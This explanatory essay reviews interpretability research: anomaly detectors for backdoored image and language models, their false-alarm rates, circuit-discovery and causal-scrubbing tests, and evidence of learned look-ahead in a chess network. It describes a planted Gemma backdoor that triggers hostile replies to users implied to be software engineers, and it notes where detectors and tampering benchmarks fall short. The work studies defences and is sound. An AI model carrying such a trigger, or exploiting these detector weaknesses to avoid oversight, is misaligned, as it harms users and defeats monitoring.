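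The paper's theoretical argument is that a backdoor has to leave ordinary performance intact, so it should depend mostly on directions in weight space along which normal behaviour hardly changes. The argument assumes a simpler geometry than real networks have, so the paper presents it as intuition.

The main image experiments covered 25 combinations of dataset and backdoor attack. A defence's rating rose if it stopped the backdoor and fell if it reduced accuracy on clean images. A defence that changes nothing gets 0.5. The best version of the method that judged images individually averaged 0.928, against 0.833 for the best existing defence. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the ratings fell to 0.63 and 0.59. Both defences then gave fairly little benefit, although a weaker attack also leaves less for a defence to prevent.

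The results for language models are stronger. One backdoor in Gemma 2 2B made the model give hostile responses whenever a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The new method's AUROC was 0.982, while the best of four activation-based detectors reached 0.761 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.554. On Llama 3.1 8B with a simpler trigger, the method's AUROC was between 0.987 and 0.992.

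The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on quirky addition problems. But the test questions were as easy as the trusted ones, the setup used the original two names, and EleutherAI's simple detectors had already solved addition under harder conditions. So this result doesn't show that it would do better on the tasks where those detectors failed.

With Gemma, the method took about 12 seconds per input on a single high-end GPU, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. Using fewer random changes would reduce this time, and in one image experiment 250 worked nearly as well as 2,000.

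### From scores to alarms

A detector with a very high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is anomalous, and a detector catches 99% of anomalies while wrongly flagging 1% of normal inputs. Out of a million inputs, it would correctly flag 99 of the 100 anomalies and wrongly flag 9,999 normal inputs, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

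Test sets tend to hide this problem because they contain so many anomalies. The language-model experiments in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* used 313 clean and 313 backdoored examples. The paper suggests choosing a threshold that gives a set false-alarm rate on trusted data, such as 5%. If only 1 input in 10,000 were anomalous, a detector with that rate would raise about 500 false alarms for every anomaly, even if it caught them all.

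The threshold may also fail on data that differs from the trusted data. The AUROC for quirky models compares Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard questions, so it can be perfect even if all of them fall beyond a threshold set on Alice's easy ones. This is a realistic worry because, when EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations on the population task, Alice's hard questions were well separated from her easy ones.

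One remedy is to screen inputs with a fast detector and check the flagged ones with a slower detector. If the second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would confirm 98 of the 99 flagged anomalies and only about 100 of the false alarms, so roughly half of the remaining flags would be correct. At 12 seconds each, checking the 10,098 flagged inputs would take 34 hours, compared with 139 days for the full million.

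It is doubtful that different detectors fail independently. Johnston and colleagues found that different activation-based detectors succeeded and failed on almost the same tasks and layers, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between their AUROCs. The correlation between an activation-based and an attribution-based detector was only 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds of feature did not improve performance. Functional attribution uses a different signal, and nobody has measured how much its errors overlap with those of activation-based detectors.

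### Planted anomalies as stand-ins

All these tests use anomalies that researchers made on purpose, so the worry about poor proxies applies to each of them. Besides varying the benchmarks, Jenner and colleagues suggested making them harder, for instance by attacking the detectors.

EleutherAI's experience supports this approach to some extent. Adding names exposed a shortcut that had made the original task too easy, and testing ten tasks kept the near-perfect arithmetic results from being mistaken for a general solution. EleutherAI's results also show how hard it is to know what a detector has found. On modular addition, detectors separated Alice-like from Bob-like prompts in Mistral very well, even though the model had barely learned to answer them differently. The detectors were presumably responding to something about the prompts that had little effect on the answers.

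But varied benchmarks can share the same artificial features. EleutherAI's tasks are all simple questions with a named character as the cue, and Johnston and colleagues thought that a real application would need benchmarks much closer to the intended task. Redwood's examples of tampering came from templates and prompts, not from an AI trying to avoid detection, and Roger and colleagues did not test their detectors against attempts at evasion. Hardening a benchmark can address the lack of evasion attempts, but it can't show that an AI's own tampering would resemble the planted examples.

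Benchmarks may also be harder than reality in some respects. In practice, an overseer might have records of failed tampering or a few known anomalies, and would want to use them. Jenner and colleagues accepted that specialised methods might then be better overall, but they preferred to start with general ones, which would at least provide baselines.

A reader of their post suggested a test with less artificial training, using prompts optimised to make an ordinary model give a fixed answer to any arithmetic question. The model's answer would then have an unusual cause without anyone having planted a backdoor. One person replied in agreement, but pointed out that when the forced answer is correct, it is hard to know how far the unusual mechanism was responsible. Researchers therefore could not confidently label these cases, which would be the most interesting ones for a detector.

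## Finding circuits, abstractions and learned search

Researchers can test a detector on anomalies they planted, but they can rarely test an explanation of a network this way because nobody knows the true mechanism in advance. Jenner's other two directions, faster circuit research and high-level explanation, therefore need tests that can show an explanation is wrong.

### Automating the search for circuits

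Circuit research treats a network as a graph. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the nodes are the attention heads and the blocks of ordinary neurons between them. Each node can affect every later node, so the graph has an edge between every such pair. A circuit is a subset of these edges. ACDC, an automatic circuit discovery algorithm, looks for one roughly as follows:

1. The researcher picks a behaviour and collects inputs that show it. For example, the language model GPT-2 small should continue "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with "Tiffany".
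2. The researcher picks a metric for how far the circuit's output is from the full model's. A common one is the KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities for the next word and is zero if they are identical.
3. The researcher prepares corrupted inputs, such as the same sentence with other names.
4. Starting at the output and working backwards, the algorithm replaces the information on one edge with what that edge carries on a corrupted input. If the metric gets worse by less than a chosen threshold, the edge stays corrupted. Otherwise the algorithm restores it.
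5. The restored edges form the circuit, which the researcher tests on new inputs.

The threshold determines how large the circuit is, and the order in which the algorithm tests edges can affect which ones it keeps. If two edges carry the same information, corrupting the first changes little, so the algorithm discards it. The second is then the only source of that information, so the algorithm keeps it. The resulting circuit reproduces the output but leaves out half of the mechanism. It is also only a list of connections, and someone still has to work out what they compute.

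Researchers have mostly averaged over inputs in the final test. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked at the worst cases instead. They tested three circuits. One completes sentences like the one about Tiffany, and another names the next undescribed parameter in a Python function's documentation. The third completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year.

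For each circuit, they measured the KL divergence on a million pairs of clean and corrupted inputs. When the model is nearly certain of one word, the divergence is about −ln p, where p is the probability the circuit gives that word. A divergence of 0.6 then means the circuit gives the word a probability of about 55%, and a divergence of 5 means less than 1%.

| Circuit | Mean, original pairs | 99th percentile, original pairs | Maximum, original pairs | Mean, mixed pairs | Maximum, mixed pairs |
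|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python parameters | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Years | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The original pairs follow the rules other researchers used to find the circuits. For the names circuit, the corrupted sentence kept the same place and object. The mixed pairs combine any clean input with any corrupted one, so the object might change from a basketball to a drink. Mixing is justified on the grounds that the published explanation of the names circuit involves only names, so the object should make no difference. This is a fair test of the explanation, but it's harsher than the one the circuit originally passed, and it accounts for most of the high averages.

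The extreme failures don't depend on it, though. With the original pairs, in one sentence Jacob gave someone a necklace after he and Stephen had fun at a house. The model correctly predicted "Stephen", while the circuit confidently predicted "Jacob". The names circuit did especially badly with kisses and necklaces, so parts of the model outside it may become active in romantic contexts. This is tentative, because basketballs also appear among the worst cases and the dataset had only eight objects. For the Python circuit, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found no pattern they could confirm statistically. The years circuit held up well, and its top answers were acceptable even in its ten worst cases.

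They also calculated how many samples such a test needs. With 1,049 independent samples, the sample's 99.5th percentile is an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence. A similar bound for the 99.9th percentile, with a smaller margin and 99.9% confidence, needs 31,236 samples. Running that many samples takes little compute for a small model, but the test doesn't measure how badly the circuit fails on the remaining inputs.

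Automation makes such checks more important, since an algorithm can produce candidate circuits much faster than people can examine them. If the algorithm minimises an average, it will tend to discard edges that matter only on rare inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* proposes giving it a worst-case metric, but doesn't try this. Such a metric could only help with failures that occur in the inputs the algorithm samples.

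### What makes an abstraction faithful

A circuit omits most of the network but describes the rest in terms of the network's own components. Jenner's *Research agenda* (2023) treats circuits as one kind of abstraction among several. Another kind groups parts of a network into modules and describes what each module does, but not how. In a hypothetical chess network, one module might propose moves and another might evaluate positions.

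Let f be a step of the detailed computation, and let τ translate detailed states into simpler ones. The abstraction is faithful if there is a simple step g such that

τ(f(x)) = g(τ(x))

for every x. Translating first and then running the simple step must give the same answer as running the detailed step and then translating. For an operation with two inputs, such as addition, τ applies to each input separately, as Jenner explains in *Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras*.

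Suppose the detailed computation adds two whole numbers. One possible abstraction keeps only whether each number is odd or even, and another keeps only whether each is greater than 9.

| Sum | Inputs odd or even? | Result odd or even? | Inputs greater than 9? | Result greater than 9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 4 = 11 | Odd, even | Odd | No, no | Yes |
| 3 + 4 = 7 | Odd, even | Odd | No, no | No |

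Parity is faithful because the parities of two numbers determine the parity of their sum. An odd number plus an even number, for example, is always odd. "Greater than 9" is not faithful, because the two sums have the same abstract inputs but different abstract results, so no rule g can give the correct result for both.

Jenner describes a similar failure in *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams*. Someone draws coloured balls from an urn and records only the product of the numbers of blue and red balls drawn so far. A product of 4 could mean four blue and one red, or two of each. If the next ball is blue, the product becomes 5 in the first case and 6 in the second. Recording both counts would solve the problem.

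Whether an abstraction works also depends on the operation. Jenner gives the example of representing a real number by a few digits starting a thousand places after the decimal point. This nearly works for addition, because each digit of a sum depends mostly on the digits in the same place, but it fails for multiplication, because each digit of a product depends on digits from very different places.

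Faithfulness alone is too easy to achieve, since an abstraction that keeps every detail is faithful and so is one that keeps nothing. So Jenner wanted an abstraction to be as small as possible while still predicting the aspects of the output that someone cares about. He admitted that much of the difficulty lay in these vague goals. He also had to let several network steps correspond to one abstract step, which his first definition didn't allow.

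Exact agreement is unrealistic for a neural network, so a practical definition needs a distribution of inputs and a measure of error. One reader thought a safety result that required exact agreement had only a 20% chance of being useful and probably left out 90% of the work. Jenner agreed that almost every useful abstraction is approximate, but he thought it reasonable to start with exact abstractions if the insights carried over to approximate ones.

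An explanation also may not need to match the network's internal structure. A simple program with a different algorithm would be very useful if it were guaranteed to behave like the network. Jenner hypothesised that, for complicated computations, approximating the internal structure is the most tractable way to approximate behaviour reliably across many inputs. *Research agenda* offers little support for this beyond intuition and some examples. The hypothesis matters a lot because a program that matches the network only on a narrow set of inputs may generalise quite differently.

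### Testing an explanation by swapping activations

Researchers usually can't write down τ for a real network. They may believe that an activation represents a certain quantity without knowing how the activation encodes it. Causal abstraction, which researchers at Stanford adapted to neural networks, and causal scrubbing, from Redwood Research, avoid this problem by swapping activations between inputs.

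Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and someone claims that one of its activations stores a + b. To test this, a researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3), and it outputs 6. The researcher then replaces the activation with its value from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the claim is correct, the activation now stores 9 and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If the activation stores only a, and the network adds b later, the output is 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. The Stanford method makes the corresponding swap in both the network and the explanation, and counts how often their outputs agree.

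Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that, according to the explanation, should have no effect. For the input (1, 2, 3), it could take the activation from (0, 3, 8), because a + b is 3 in both, so the output should stay at 6. If the activation stores only a, the output falls to 5.

This example also shows a weakness of causal scrubbing, which compares averages over many inputs. A swap in the opposite direction makes the output too high by 1, so if the researcher measured the average output, the errors would cancel and the false explanation would pass. Measuring the error on each input separately avoids this.

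Causal scrubbing also accepts an explanation in which every detail of every activation matters, because such an explanation allows no swaps. The Stanford method can reject it. But causal scrubbing is stricter in another way, because it can send values from different inputs along each path through the network, even where the paths share a component. The computation this requires can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

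Both methods check only the final output, so an explanation can include invented mechanisms as long as they don't affect the result. Full causal abstraction would rule these out by also comparing the intermediate values, but that requires the translations that the swaps were meant to avoid.

With locally consistent abstractions, the researcher trains a translation for each part of the explanation and checks whether each step follows from the one before. This excludes invented mechanisms, but it can accept an explanation that mentions only one of two identical mechanisms whose results the network averages. The swapping methods would reject that explanation. Local checks are also less sensitive to small errors that grow. For example, a simulation of a double pendulum with slightly rounded numbers soon diverges from the precise one, although every step is almost correct. The local method would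 find only a small error, while the other methods would find a very large one.

None of these methods is the strictest in every case, and it isn't clear that an explanation should have to pass all of them. A duplicate mechanism may not matter to someone explaining the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs, but someone who plans to delete the mechanism needs to know about both copies. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) gives some evidence that the tests work, at least on artificial graphs with a known structure. Causal scrubbing identified true hypotheses about these graphs and measured how wrong the false ones were, although the paper also reports limitations.

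### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner had been willing to give up some of a circuit's precision to explain more complicated behaviour. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* for Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate program for searching through possible moves. They studied only the network, which picks a move after a single pass through its layers. Without the search program, it still had a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

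The network might play this well by recognising patterns on the current board alone, or it might also use predictions of later moves. It learned from the results of an earlier model's searches, so its training favoured moves that a search would find.

This network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a word, so it has separate activations for each square. This makes it unusually easy to investigate where the network stores information about a move.

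Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best continuation of at least three moves, counting both players' moves. They discarded puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve, because simple patterns might be enough for those. They also discarded those that Leela itself got wrong, because they wouldn't know which future moves to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

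If Leela uses the rook's future move to choose the knight move, the activations on h4 should matter before any piece has moved there. To test this, they made a small change to each board that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced the activations on one square in one layer with those from the changed board.

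In layer 10, doing this on the square where the third move ends reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55. This comparison left out the square where the first move ends and the square they had changed, since both should matter anyway.

Another intervention targeted an attention head in layer 12 that often moves information from the square where the third move ends to the square where the first move ends, where the network needs it to choose a move. The researchers set the one number controlling this transfer, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect.

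They also identified 78 heads, out of 360, whose connections between squares resemble the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When a rook made the third move, for example, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, except back to its starting square. This should hide the consequences of the move without hiding the move itself. They tested this on puzzles with continuations longer than three moves, and the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of them. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

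Finally, they trained a probe to predict the square where the third move would end, given where the first one ended. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe on a network with random weights was right 15% of the time, so the probe alone doesn't explain the 92%.

The probe shows only that the information is present. Jenner told Filan in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* that removing the direction found by the probe often damaged play, but so did other changes of similar size. The researchers could not use the probe to make Leela choose a different move. The interventions are better evidence that Leela uses the information, although connecting them to future moves requires more interpretation. Together, the probe and the interventions make a good case for look-ahead, because it's hard to see why these particular squares and connections would matter so much otherwise.

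Some puzzles, however, showed no effect. Jenner could explain many of these after examining them, but he accepted that his explanations might not convince readers. The effects were also weaker when the first two moves ended on different squares. The two moves ended on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection. In the selected puzzles, this was usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece, so the result may depend partly on how Leela handles sacrifices.

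The study doesn't establish that Leela runs a general search algorithm. A search compares different lines of play, but Jenner and colleagues followed only one line per puzzle. Leela might start from a desirable checkmate and work out how to prepare for it, or it might evaluate the likely continuation of each available move, and the experiments don't distinguish between these. The explanation also doesn't specify a simpler computation to run alongside the network, so nobody can yet check whether it is faithful in the sense defined above.

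Jenner briefly tried a test for branching but never published it. In a few positions with two ways to start a winning sequence, intervening on only one left Leela's evaluation high, while intervening on both made it drop. This is what one would expect if Leela represented both options and needed only one to work. But he had set up the positions by hand and didn't find an easy way to repeat the test across many puzzles.

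Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, using similar mechanisms for different distances, and found evidence that it considers several sequences of moves. This is closer to search, but a search would also have to evaluate the alternatives and choose between them. The behaviour varied greatly with the position, so the results don't support a single description of how Leela plays.

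*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the look-ahead tests on "forgotten" puzzles, which the 2024 study had excluded, to find out whether the look-ahead fails or something else overrides it. In these puzzles, the correct move keeps only some residual probability. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors, meaning general preferences acquired in training, override look-ahead. If so, a correct account of the look-ahead would not be enough to predict Leela's move.

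Jenner started the project partly because AI safety researchers worry about models that plan internally, and he hoped the work would lead to general methods for detecting it. In hindsight, he thought the project's effect on reducing catastrophic risk was "probably not that amazing". Chess is a simple domain with unusually clean signs of look-ahead, and he suspected that planning in a language model might look quite different.
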